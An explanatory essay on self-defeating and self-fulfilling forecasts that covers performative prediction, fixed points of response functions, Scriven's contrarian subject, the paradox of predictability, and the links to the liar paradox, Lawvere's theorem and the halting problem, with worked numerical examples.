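# Forecasts that cannot come true once announced: contrarian responses, thresholds and what a forecaster can do

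## What does it mean for a forecast to have no self-consistent value?

A self-defeating forecast is one whose announcement makes it inaccurate. For example, a navigation service tells drivers that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Or a health agency warns of a wave of infections, the government restricts gatherings, and the wave never comes. A self-fulfilling forecast is the opposite, as when depositors read that a bank is about to fail and their withdrawals bring it down. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it inaccurate because people act on it. Machine-learning researchers now study the same effect as performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes the data.

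A forecaster who knows how people will react to a self-defeating forecast can often adjust the number so that it is accurate after they react. In harder cases no such number exists, and people's reaction to any forecast she announces will make it wrong.

### The response function and the outbreak example

For an event that either happens or does not, let p be the announced forecast of its chance, a number from 0 to 1. The response function r(p) gives the event's true chance once p is announced. It reflects all the effects of the announcement, including who hears it, what they do and how far they believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses the role of belief in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if r(p) = p.

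The test can be shown on a graph of r, with the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the true chance on the vertical axis. A forecast is accurate wherever the graph meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. If the graph never meets the diagonal, no announced forecast can be accurate.

Now suppose a disease has an 80% chance of breaking out in a city without restrictions and a 10% chance with them. The authority imposes restrictions only when the announced forecast is 50% or more. So r(p) = 0.8 for p below 0.5, and r(p) = 0.1 for p of 0.5 or more.

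| Announced forecast | Authority's action | True chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | none | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | restricts | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | restricts | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The values between these are not accurate either. A forecast below 0.5 would have to equal 0.8 to be accurate, and a forecast of 0.5 or more would have to equal 0.1, so neither is possible. The error is always more than 0.3. It approaches 0.3 as the forecast rises towards the threshold, and is at least 0.4 for forecasts at or above it.

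*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half. Many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. The true chance is therefore 0 when the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, so no forecast can match it. Some writers call this the prophet's dilemma.

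The problem arises even if the forecaster knows the whole function r. If she announces 0.8 and writes 0.1 in her notebook, that private forecast is accurate. If she announces nothing, the authority does not act, and a private forecast of 0.8 is accurate. Private forecasts avoid the problem because nobody can react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private from public predictions in this way, and only public ones can fail as the table shows.

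A forecast that is not self-consistent can mislead people who rely on it, such as a hospital that hires staff for an 80% risk when the announcement has cut the risk to 10%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adopt self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude nothing useful from a report if the true chance may be far above or below the reported one. Even so, announcing 80% may be the best thing the forecaster could do for the city, and Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast need not come with a desirable outcome.

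### Why a smooth response always allows an accurate forecast

The outbreak example depends on a sudden change at 0.5. Suppose instead that r is continuous, and let g(p) = r(p) − p, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the forecast. Since chances lie between 0 and 1, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g must then equal 0 for some p, and that forecast is accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with the impossible task of drawing a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

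This result dates to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, each proved that an accurate public prediction exists if the response is continuous and the quantity is bounded. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts over more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues add a condition under which exactly one forecast is accurate. For any two forecasts, the resulting true chances must be closer together than the forecasts are, by some fixed factor.

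In one of the models in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), a confident election forecast pulls the race back towards even because the favourite's supporters stay at home. Suppose the favourite would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. By Chan's formula, publishing 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, so the forecast makes itself wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing 73.4%, which lowers the chance to 73.4%.

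A forecast can have a self-consistent value even when the response to it is steep. Suppose the authority in the outbreak example wavers near its threshold, so that its chance of restricting rises linearly from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at a forecast of 0.55. Over that range, the true chance falls by seven points for every point added to the forecast. The graph still meets the diagonal at 0.49375, where the authority has about a 44% chance of restricting.

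A forecaster may be unable to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far suppliers will believe her, and may never learn which forecast is the accurate one. There may also be no such forecast to find. Using a general model of exchange under uncertainty, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) shows that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

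### Three ways for the accurate forecast to go missing

A defier is a person or device that hears a forecast of its own action and does the opposite. If the forecaster may say only "left" or "right", the defier goes the other way in each case, so both forecasts are false. With 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", r(1) = 0 and r(0) = 1, and there are no reports in between through which a graph could pass. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education*, objected to Simon that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. He is right about yes-or-no reports of a single choice, though philosophers dispute whether such a defier is therefore unpredictable. The objection is weaker against Simon's own subject, because vote shares in an electorate of millions, though not strictly continuous, change in tiny steps.

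No forecast is accurate in the outbreak example because the response function r has a downward jump, a sudden fall at a threshold. At 0.5 the difference g drops from nearly +0.3 to −0.4 and skips zero. An upward jump cannot cause this problem, because g has to get from zero or above at the left end to zero or below at the right end, and an upward jump moves it the other way. If the two numbers were exchanged, so that r was 0.1 below the threshold and 0.8 at or above it, 0.1 and 0.8 would both be accurate forecasts. Some downward jumps are harmless too. If restrictions had cut the risk only to 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 would be accurate.

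An accurate forecast may also exist but not be one the forecaster is allowed to report. The wavering authority's accurate forecast is 0.49375. If the forecaster can publish only whole percentages, announcing 49% makes the true chance 52%, and announcing 50% makes it 45%. Rounding moves the forecast by less than one point in either case, but the authority responds so steeply that the gap between the forecast and the true chance is eight times the rounding. One more decimal place nearly removes the error, since announcing 49.4% makes the true chance 49.2%. Finer reports don't help with the authority that has a sharp threshold, because no number in the interval is accurate.

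### Several accurate forecasts

A response function may also meet the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw money according to the prediction. Their formula, r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), has accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 75% produces a true chance of about 77% and a forecast of 30% produces about 25%, both further from 60%.

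A forecaster can also have several self-consistent values and no clear way to choose among them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, whether her startup will succeed. If the oracle announced a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that probability would become correct. Whichever it reports affects her company's chances, and her question gives it no basis for choosing. Heitzig holds that the usual problem with self-consistency is having too many such values rather than none. That is fair when the response to a forecast is smooth, but the response in the outbreak example is not.

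### Stable and optimal predictors

Machine learning has two terms for these situations, both defined in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from a distribution map, which assigns to each predictive model the data that would result from deploying it, and judges a model by its loss, the average penalty for its errors. A model is performatively stable if no alternative would have a lower loss on the data that results from deploying that model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that would result from its own deployment.

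For a single probability under the squared penalty, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, because on fixed data the best number to report is the true chance. So the outbreak example has no stable forecast. A forecaster who keeps updating to the latest observed frequency announces 0.8, sees outbreaks 10% of the time, announces 0.1, sees them 80% of the time, and goes back to 0.8. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

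An optimal forecast still exists. The penalty is (y − p)², where y is 1 if the outbreak comes and 0 if it does not. At p = 0.5 the penalty is 0.25 either way. The expected penalty is 0.16 + (0.8 − p)² for a lower forecast and 0.09 + (p − 0.1)² for a higher one, and both exceed 0.25. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is therefore 0.5, which is 40 percentage points above the true chance of 0.1 once it is announced.

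The stable and optimal forecasts can also differ when the response is smooth. With one choice of numbers, a biased coin in the same paper lands heads with chance 0.7 + 0.1(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast. The stable forecast is about 72.2%. The optimal one is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%, because the higher forecast makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the forecast's error raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way steering, as opposed to learning.

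### Four senses of "accurate"

A point forecast names one outcome without giving a probability, and in the simplest sense it is accurate if that outcome happens. Suppose the authority in the outbreak example imposes restrictions when it hears "outbreak" and does nothing when it hears "no outbreak". The first forecast comes true one time in ten and the second one time in five, so a point forecast can still succeed by luck. It never succeeds against someone who reliably defies it.

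A probability forecast p is accurate if it equals r(p), the true chance of the event once the forecast is announced. In the outbreak example, no forecast is accurate in this sense. A single case cannot show whether a forecast was accurate, since an outbreak is possible whether its chance is 10% or 80%.

Forecasts may also be right on average, meaning that the mean forecast over many cases equals the share of cases in which the event happens. If a hundred cities all follow the outbreak rule, a forecaster could announce 0.4 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. The fifty cities without restrictions can expect 40 outbreaks and the fifty with restrictions can expect 5, for a total of 45 in a hundred, which matches the mean forecast of 0.45. However, the forecast for each city differs from its actual probability of an outbreak by 0.4.

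Calibration is stricter because it requires events given a chance of p to happen a share p of the time, for each value of p the forecaster uses. The forecasts for the hundred cities fail this test, because outbreaks follow the 40% forecasts 80% of the time. But calibrated forecasts need not give the true chance in each case. If a hundred cities ignore forecasts, half with a risk of 80% and half with a risk of 10%, and the forecaster announces 45% for all of them, about 45 outbreaks follow. The forecasts are then calibrated, although no city had a 45% risk.

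Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats the last three senses as versions of one requirement, that forecasting errors average to zero when weighted by functions of the case and the forecast. If the only weight is a constant, the forecasts need only be right on average. If every bounded function is allowed as a weight, they must match the true chance in each case. Calibration falls between these two requirements. His predictors may draw their forecasts at random, so he does not need the continuity assumption used in the 1954 proofs.

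## Can someone who always does the opposite of the forecast be predicted?

A forecaster cannot truthfully tell a defier what he will do, but she may still be able to predict it privately. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some defiers cannot be predicted even privately. Philosophers debated his claim through the 1960s and 1970s and returned to it after 2010 as a puzzle about what anyone could know in advance if the laws of nature were exact.

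### Scriven's argument

Scriven noticed that a forecast can defeat itself without being announced, if its subject works it out. For example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to sell him collision cover. The driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

He then described a subject who gains more from surprising the forecaster than he could lose by taking his worst option. Suppose a man has two options, worth 10 and 7 to him, and surprising the forecaster is worth a further 5. Taking the worse option when she expects the better one gives him 12, while taking the better one as she expects gives him 10. He will therefore go against any forecast he knows about. If he doesn't know the forecast, he can toss a coin, which leaves her an even chance of guessing right. If he can work out what she predicts,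 he does better because he surprises her every time. Scriven puts the gain at the value of surprise divided by the number of options, here 2.5.

The argument needs three conditions. The subject must choose rationally between at least two options he is able to take. He must want strongly enough to falsify the forecast, as in the example. And he must know what information the forecaster has about him, including any general laws she relies on, and be able to work out what follows from it before he has to choose.

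Now suppose her information correctly implies that he will go left. She reasons correctly, so she predicts this. He works out her prediction and goes right, which contradicts the supposition. So her information either implies something false about his choice or implies nothing about it. If all her information is true, it cannot imply anything false, so it implies nothing about his choice and she has no prediction.

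Learning more about the contrarian does not help the forecaster, because under the last condition he has the new information too. Scriven thought this a stronger result than the familiar fact that announced forecasts can go wrong. A forecaster can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but here she cannot make a forecast at all.

Scriven allowed some exceptions. A forecaster can predict the subject if he is wrong about what she knows. Scriven advises a forecaster with secret information to save it until a great deal is at stake, since acting on it gives it away. A bystander who knows that the forecaster has predicted "left" can predict that the subject will go right, unless the subject wants to defy the bystander too and knows what the bystander knows. With only two options, the subject cannot defy both of them when their predictions differ.

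Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to show that people can do the opposite of what someone predicts. A forecaster guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An all-knowing forecaster would also have to say "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching hers. If Scriven defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment is a reasonable way to show that a person can disobey an announced forecast, which few people would doubt. But the argument also requires that he could work out a forecast nobody had announced, and the experiment does not show this.

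Scriven pointed out that a computer could easily be programmed to defy predictions. Since a computer may follow exact laws throughout, he concluded that determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, is either false or does not imply that everything is predictable. He chose the second alternative. In his view, determinism implies only that we can explain exactly, after the fact, why the subject chose as it did.

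*On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Suppes, 1964) is a reply to Scriven that Suppes read at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in May 1963, before Scriven's paper was published. Later discussion credits Suppes with the point that the situation is fully determined, so nothing in it is essentially unpredictable. Scriven would accept that the situation may be fully determined, but he denies that a determined choice must be foreseeable.

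### Can both sides finish their calculations?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argued that Scriven relied on an unstated premise, that the forecaster can finish her calculation. Scriven says only that the subject can finish his copy of it, but the argument needs both. If the forecaster does not finish, her failure shows only that she needed more time or a faster computer. If the subject does not finish, he doesn't know which forecast to defy.

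How much the forecaster and the subject must each calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose for simplicity that predicting the subject takes one step more than he uses, and that copying the forecaster takes one step more than she uses. A forecaster with 1,000 steps can then finish only if the subject has 999 or fewer. Each needs more steps than the other to finish, so they cannot both finish.

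| Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecaster only | Her prediction is correct, because the subject cannot find it out in time |
| Subject only | She has no prediction and must guess |
| Neither | She guesses and he cannot tell what she guessed |
| Both | Her prediction is false, as Scriven says |

Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that the last row is possible the Compatibility Premise. They think it is easy to accept by accident because "both can finish" has two meanings. For any given subject, some forecaster could calculate enough to predict him, and for any given forecaster, some subject could calculate enough to copy her. Both statements are true, but neither implies that a forecaster and a subject could both finish their calculations when matched against each other. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

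They accept that for every possible forecaster there is a possible subject she cannot predict, but they reject Scriven's conclusion that there could be a subject whom nobody could predict. They agree with him that a forecaster gains nothing by second-guessing herself, because a subject who can copy her calculation will defy her final prediction however often she reverses it.

Scriven might answer that the subject can calculate for as long as he likes and choose only when he has finished. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict such a subject, but they deny that one could exist. If the subject can have unlimited time, so can the forecaster. If either of them finished calculating, the other could finish later, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both of them calculate forever.

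One of their reasons for rejecting the premise is that it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which won't persuade anyone who accepts that conclusion. But the burden of proof is on Scriven, and the example with steps shows that the premise can fail. It does hold in some ordinary cases. If a psychologist predicts a man's choice by putting his test scores into a published formula, the man can apply the same formula and do something else. Both finish their calculations, and the prediction fails. But the psychologist left the man's defiance out of her calculation, so her failure doesn't show that a better forecaster would fail too.

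### What changes when the forecaster tells him

The reply from Lewis and Richardson no longer works if the forecaster announces her prediction. The subject doesn't have to copy her calculation, and doing the opposite of what he hears takes almost no thought, so extra computing power gives her no advantage. Lewis and Richardson themselves say that a subject who hears the prediction will act against it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that when the predictor must reveal her prediction, what matters is that it reaches the device before the device acts, however fast she calculates. She could announce it too late for anyone to react, but that would hardly count as a forecast.

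The remaining result is therefore narrower than Scriven's, but it needs no premise about calculation. If a working defier receives a forecast of his choice between two options and has time to act on it, the forecast is false, however much the forecaster knows and however long she calculates. This follows from the definition of a defier, so it doesn't show whether any real person is one, which has to be tested by experiment.

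It also doesn't rule out private forecasts, since a forecaster who has said "left" can still write down "right". If she says nothing, the subject turns his head for his usual reasons, and someone who knew enough about him might predict which way. Staying silent fails only if he can reconstruct her forecast in time, and then it matters again who finishes calculating first. It is certain that nobody can tell a defier the truth about his choice, but in that case a correct private forecast exists. Scriven's other claim, that in some cases no forecast exists at all, depends on the Compatibility Premise.

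### The box with two lights

Recent philosophers usually discuss the announced version, under the name "paradox of predictability". In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to announce its predictions to a box that shows a green light when it receives the prediction "red" and a red light when it receives "green". Ismael calls this box a counterpredictive device.

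The box is easy to build and compatible with determinism. A short computer program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit does the same job. But pairing the box with an intelligence that knows the past and the laws is puzzling. If the past and the laws fix the colour, the intelligence should predict it correctly, but if the box works, the announced prediction must be wrong. Ismael compares this to time travel stories, such as the one about a man who sets out to kill his grandfather before his father is conceived. In a deterministic world, complete knowledge of the past amounts to knowledge of the future, and the announcement gives that knowledge to a machine built to prevent that future.

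In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst pointed out that this is not strictly a paradox. No possible world contains both a correct prediction and a working box that receives it, since a working box always does the opposite of the prediction. That leaves the question of why a perfect predictor cannot give its prediction to a working box. Dorst reports that Garrett and Joaquin see no need for an explanation beyond the logical impossibility.

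Part of the explanation is where the predictor is. Dorst credits a 2010 paper by Rummens and Cuypers with stressing that the prediction must be a physical event in the same world as the box. An observer outside that world, who watches without affecting it, can foresee that the predictor inside will say "green" and that the box will show red.

Let P be the colour that the inside predictor announces and A the colour that the box shows. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix both. The outside observer can always make a correct prediction, P\* = A, because P\* is not part of the world and changes nothing in it. The inside predictor is correct only if P = A, and determinism does not guarantee that these two values agree. Here they never do, because the box always shows the opposite of P.

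The inside predictor fails because her forecast reaches the box. A bystander who hears her say "green" can write down "red" and be right, as long as his note stays out of the box. An outsider who intervenes in the world fails as she does. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, shows this with a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The predictor must forecast "it will fall" by putting the block where it props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it where the domino falls. Even if she knows everything about the dominoes, she cannot forecast correctly under this rule, because placing the block brings about the opposite of what it signifies.

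### Ignorance, guesswork and the laws of nature

Ismael's explanation is that no perfect predictor could exist inside the world. To calculate the future, the predictor would need to know the total state of the world at some time, and she cannot know that. Suppose Newton's physics is true and she has listed every object she has found. Her list doesn't determine what happens in the next second unless she adds that nothing else exists, because an object she missed could exert a force that changes the outcome. However many objects she observes, she cannot conclude from those observations that the list is complete.

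In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so the forecast can draw only on events whose light has had time to reach the predictor. The box acts later, when light from further away has had time to arrive. If the box's light comes on one second after the forecast, a burst of radiation that was 200,000 kilometres away at the moment of the forecast can reach the box first, in about two thirds of a second, and the predictor could have had no signal of it. Determinism still holds in the sense that the state of the whole world fixes the future, but the part she could have learned about by the time of her forecast does not fix what the box will do.

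This explains why nobody can be perfectly certain of any forecast, but not what is special about the box, since astronomers face the same ignorance and predict eclipses very well. Ismael has another argument for that, about interference. The prediction is one of the causes of the colour, so the predictor must first predict her own prediction, which she must then revise, and revise again. Most forecasts interfere with their subject too little to matter, but with the box the interference guarantees an error.

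Dorst objects to the argument from ignorance on the ground that the predictor does not need to know the total state, because she might guess it. If she guessed right and calculated correctly from the true laws, she would get the right colour, and yet the box would make her prediction false. In Dorst's example, Avi has an educated guess about the laws and the past state of the universe. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate next week what her guess implies about the box and feed the result into it. If he succeeds, her guess must be wrong. It seems very odd that his plans should count as evidence against her beliefs about the distant past.

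Dorst's solution is Humeanism about laws. This view, named after David Hume, holds that laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, and so a kind of summary of history. On the more common view, laws make things happen or limit what can happen. Dorst compares laws to a melody, which consists of its notes and does not produce them. If someone had to guess a melody by playing a note on the same piano, the guess would change the melody. Likewise, Trey's announcement and the box's response are part of the history that the laws summarise, so if the supposed laws lead to a false prediction, they were never the true summary. Ismael proposed a Humean solution in a 2016 book, before she turned to the argument from ignorance.

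Dorst acknowledges that this solution works only if the future does not yet exist when the predictor makes her forecast. If it did exist, the complete history, and with it the laws, would already be there for her to guess. Many philosophers think that relativity counts against the view that the future does not yet exist.

There seems to be a simpler answer, based on Syrakos's analysis of a predictor inside the world. He imagines a computer in a sealed room with the dominoes. It simulates the whole room, including itself, and must then move the block to show its prediction. When the simulation reaches the moment at which the computer's arm moves, it needs its own result, which does not exist yet. Whether the computer assumes that the domino will fall or stand, continuing the simulation gives the opposite outcome.

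Trey is in the same position. To calculate the colour completely, he would have to include his own calculation and its result, and no result is consistent with what the box does. He will therefore make a mistake or fail to finish, and Avi's guess about the universe may still be true. Dorst considers predictors who cannot calculate the future and replies that they could guess the answer instead. But Dorst also grants, in a note, that it is obvious why nobody can guess the colour correctly when the guess goes into the box. If the problem lies in the calculation, the paradox gives us little reason to change our view of laws or of time.

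Gijsbers offered another account in 2021. According to Dorst, Gijsbers thinks the solution has to do with the similarity between the box and Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Syrakos objects that Turing's problem allows unlimited time, whereas the box lights up at a known moment. The difference is real, but both arguments use a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted about it.

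### Determinism and free will

Some writers have hoped the paradox would show that determinism leaves room for free choice. Syrakos says he would like people to have a free will that physics does not control, and he begins with an argument for it. Suppose a computer simulates every molecule in his body and predicts that in two minutes he will get up and go to the fridge. He reads this, stays at his desk and watches videos for an hour. He seems to have overridden the laws of physics.

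He rejects the argument because Ismael's box, which is just two lights and some wiring, can also do the opposite of what is predicted, and nobody supposes that it has free will. Once the person reads the prediction, the simulation no longer describes his situation, unless it included his reading it. If his brain works deterministically, the same laws that would have sent him to the fridge keep him at his desk after he reads the forecast. Scriven put "free will" in quotation marks and meant by it only the ability to do the opposite of what someone predicts.

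The paradox doesn't support indeterminism either. A box that chose its colour by pure chance would match the announced forecast about half the time, so it would defy forecasts much less often than a reliably wired box. Syrakos similarly argues that if the laws governing the dominoes allowed one to fall despite the block, the predictor might sometimes be right.

Syrakos concludes that we can learn nothing from the paradox about whether determinism is true or whether people are free, only that nobody can predict something correctly while acting to make the prediction false. He seems to be right about the announced forecasts. Whether determinism implies predictability in general is less settled, because a predictor inside the world has limits unrelated to defiance. He argues that a computer could not predict its own future in full even without the box, since its memory would have to hold a description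 of its own later memory along with everything else.

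## Is a self-defeating forecast a version of the liar paradox or the halting problem?

The defier, the liar paradox and Alan Turing's proof about halting programs share one short argument but have different consequences. The liar paradox threatens to make logic contradictory, Turing's proof shows that no program can correctly determine whether every program will halt on every input, and the defier only makes a forecaster wrong.

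### Swapping yes and no

A rule that swaps "yes" and "no" has no fixed point, because it changes both answers. This becomes a problem when an answer must be the same after the swap as before it.

The liar sentence is "This sentence is false." If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it means. If it is false, then things are as it describes, so it is true.

Turing's problem concerns computer programs, some of which finish (or "halt") while others run forever. Suppose a programmer had a tester, a program that could always tell whether any given program halts on any given input. She could then write a contrary program that reads the text of a program and uses the tester to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the tester's answer is "halts", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it halts. When she runs the contrary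 program on its own text, whichever answer the tester gives is wrong, so no such tester can exist.

The defier does the same with a forecast.

| Case | What goes into the swap | What comes out | What we have to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | The sentence's truth value | The opposite truth value | A language that can describe the truth of all its own sentences |
| Halting | The tester's answer | The opposite behaviour | The tester |
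| Defier | The announced forecast | The opposite action | The accuracy of that forecast |

### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that many arguments of this kind are instances of one theorem. He stated it in category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures. Yanofsky restates it with ordinary sets and functions in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

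The theorem is that if a table has the same labels for its rows and columns, and every possible way of filling in a row appears as one of its rows, then any rule for changing entries must leave at least one entry unchanged. We can prove this by applying the rule to each entry on the diagonal, where the row and column labels match. The results form a possible row, so they are already in the table, say as row a. The entry in row a, column a is therefore both the original diagonal entry and the changed one, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

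The swap changes both "yes" and "no", so no table of yes-or-no entries can contain every possible row. Higuchi (2025) proves in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that an ordinary table can contain every possible row only if there is just one kind of entry. For ordinary sets, *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) therefore uses the theorem in reverse, to show that some row must be missing from the table.

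To see what the missing row means for forecasting, suppose three numbered forecasters each predict whether each of three numbered people will go left or right. Each person listens to the forecaster with his own number and does the opposite of what that forecaster predicted for him.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | left | left | right |
| Forecaster 2 | right | right | left |
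| Forecaster 3 | right | left | left |
| What they do | right | left | right |

The bottom row differs from each forecaster's row on the diagonal, so every forecaster is wrong about somebody. A fourth forecaster could predict all three people correctly, but she would be wrong about a fourth person who heard her forecast and did the opposite. Even so, every person in the table has a forecaster who is right about him, and Forecaster 3 is right about two of them. Lewis and Richardson made the same distinction in their reply to Scriven.

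Yanofsky also shows that the entries don't have to be on the diagonal, as long as every forecaster has at least one person who defies her, whatever his number. Yanofsky therefore asks, without answering, whether self-reference matters to these arguments. Self-reference is harmless in some cases, such as Higuchi's short program that prints its own text.

### Do more possible answers help?

One response to the liar is to allow a third value, "meaningless", for sentences that are neither true nor false. Yanofsky discusses the standard reply, a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is false or meaningless." If it is true, it is false or meaningless, and if it is false or meaningless, it is true. None of the three values can be assigned consistently, so the paradox returns.

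Extra answers help only if the response rule leaves one of them unchanged. If a person responds to a forecast p by doing the thing with probability 1 − p, a forecaster who can announce any probability can accurately announce one half, because the person will then do it with probability one half. In the outbreak example, no probability is accurate once announced, because the authority responds at a sharp threshold.

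When the range of possible answers is unlimited, there may be no correct forecast to announce, even if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. In an example from Syrakos, a physics student must predict what a timer will show when a pencil hits the floor, and she gives her prediction by holding the pencil for that many seconds before dropping it. A pencil takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. If she predicts 2 seconds, the timer shows 2.45, and every other prediction is also 0.45 seconds too low. The timer reading changes continuously with her prediction, but the 1954 proofs do not apply because they require a bounded quantity and times have no upper limit.

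### Where the likeness ends

The liar sentence is a problem for logic because each step towards the contradiction seems acceptable. We can form the sentence in English, and we ordinarily assume that "it is raining" is true exactly when it is raining. Alfred Tarski's theorem gives the formal version. As Higuchi states it, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can contain a formula for truth that provably agrees with every one of the theory's own sentences. A richer language can still describe truth in the original one, much as a bystander can write down the correct colour for Ismael's box.

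Yanofsky thinks these are limitations rather than paradoxes, and that a paradox appears when we ignore a limitation. He gives the example of a village where the barber shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. Asking who shaves the barber leads to a contradiction, so no such village can exist. Turing's argument works the same way. We assume there is a program that can test whether any program halts, derive a contradiction and conclude that there is no such tester.

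A defier and a forecaster who announces a prediction of what he will do can both exist. Her prediction is wrong, but this leads to a contradiction only if we also assume that she is always right. With that assumption the argument becomes like Turing's, and we can conclude that no forecaster is always right if she must announce her predictions to a defier who always succeeds in acting against them.

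Dzhafarov (2023), reviewing an earlier version of Syrakos's paper, argued that the difference between the defier and the liar has implications for determinism. He imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether the demon himself will move or stay put in exactly one hour. The demon knows he can go against any prediction he makes, so he never settles on one. Dzhafarov considers this prediction problem a variant of the liar. But there is no further fact about whether the liar sentence is "really" true, whereas in an hour the demon will in fact either move or stay. Dzhafarov concludes that either determinism somehow stops the demon from going against his predictions or determinism is compatible with unpredictability.

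Syrakos draws no lesson about determinism from the paradox, and he rewrites the puzzle without the word "prediction". In his domino example, the task is then to put the block in the slot that props up the last domino and have that domino fall, or to put it in the other slot and have the domino stand. This is impossible, and nobody would find that mysterious.

Dzhafarov is right that the demon's action is a fact even though the demon cannot predict it, and that the liar sentence has no corresponding fact. This doesn't show that the action is unpredictable in general, because an observer who does not influence the demon may be able to predict it. Syrakos accepts that a physical system cannot fully predict itself, so the two disagree less about what the demon can do than about whether to call its action "unpredictable".

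### Does Turing's proof limit physical predictors?

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács concludes that no all-knowing predictor can exist within the physical world, and that "scientific determinism", the doctrine that science could in principle calculate every event exactly in advance, therefore contradicts itself.

One of the arguments adapts a thought experiment by Donald MacKay. Suppose Peter's brain works like a clockwork mechanism, and a computer calculates his next decision from the laws of nature and the state of his brain. Peter reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. If the computer starts again from the new state, the same thing happens when Peter reads the new result, and so on without end.

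This argument has a gap. If the laws and the facts about Peter imply his decision, they still imply it after we add the prediction to the facts, because extra premises never remove a conclusion. So the first calculation must have left out the fact that Peter would read the prediction. A calculation that includes this fact has to produce a prediction that stays true after he reads it, and there may well be one. If the monitor shows that Peter will go to lunch and he was hungry anyway, he goes to lunch. The argument rules out a correct prediction only if Peter is a defier.

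Takács also relies on Gijsbers, who claims that the paradox follows from Turing's proof. On this account, the forecaster doesn't have to announce anything or even be part of the physical world. If the subject can carry out the forecaster's procedure himself, he can work out her secret forecast and do the opposite. This argument is close to Scriven's and has the same weakness, since it works only if the subject finishes the calculation before he acts.

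Syrakos illustrates his objection that Turing's problem allows unlimited time by imagining a simulation of an immortal man's body, run to find out whether the man will ever start smoking. The simulation will eventually show it if he does, but if he never does, the researchers still won't know, however many thousands of years they add. By contrast, anyone can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it that far.

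But the swap also works with a deadline, as long as the defier is quick enough. Suppose the question is whether a program halts within a million steps. A tester that needs half a million steps to answer can be wrong, because a contrary program can run the tester, get its answer and do the opposite in the time left. A tester that runs the program for the full million steps is safe, because a contrary program that tries to copy this test is still calculating at the deadline, and the correct answer is that it has not halted. The outcome in Lewis and Richardson's example also depended on who could finish first.

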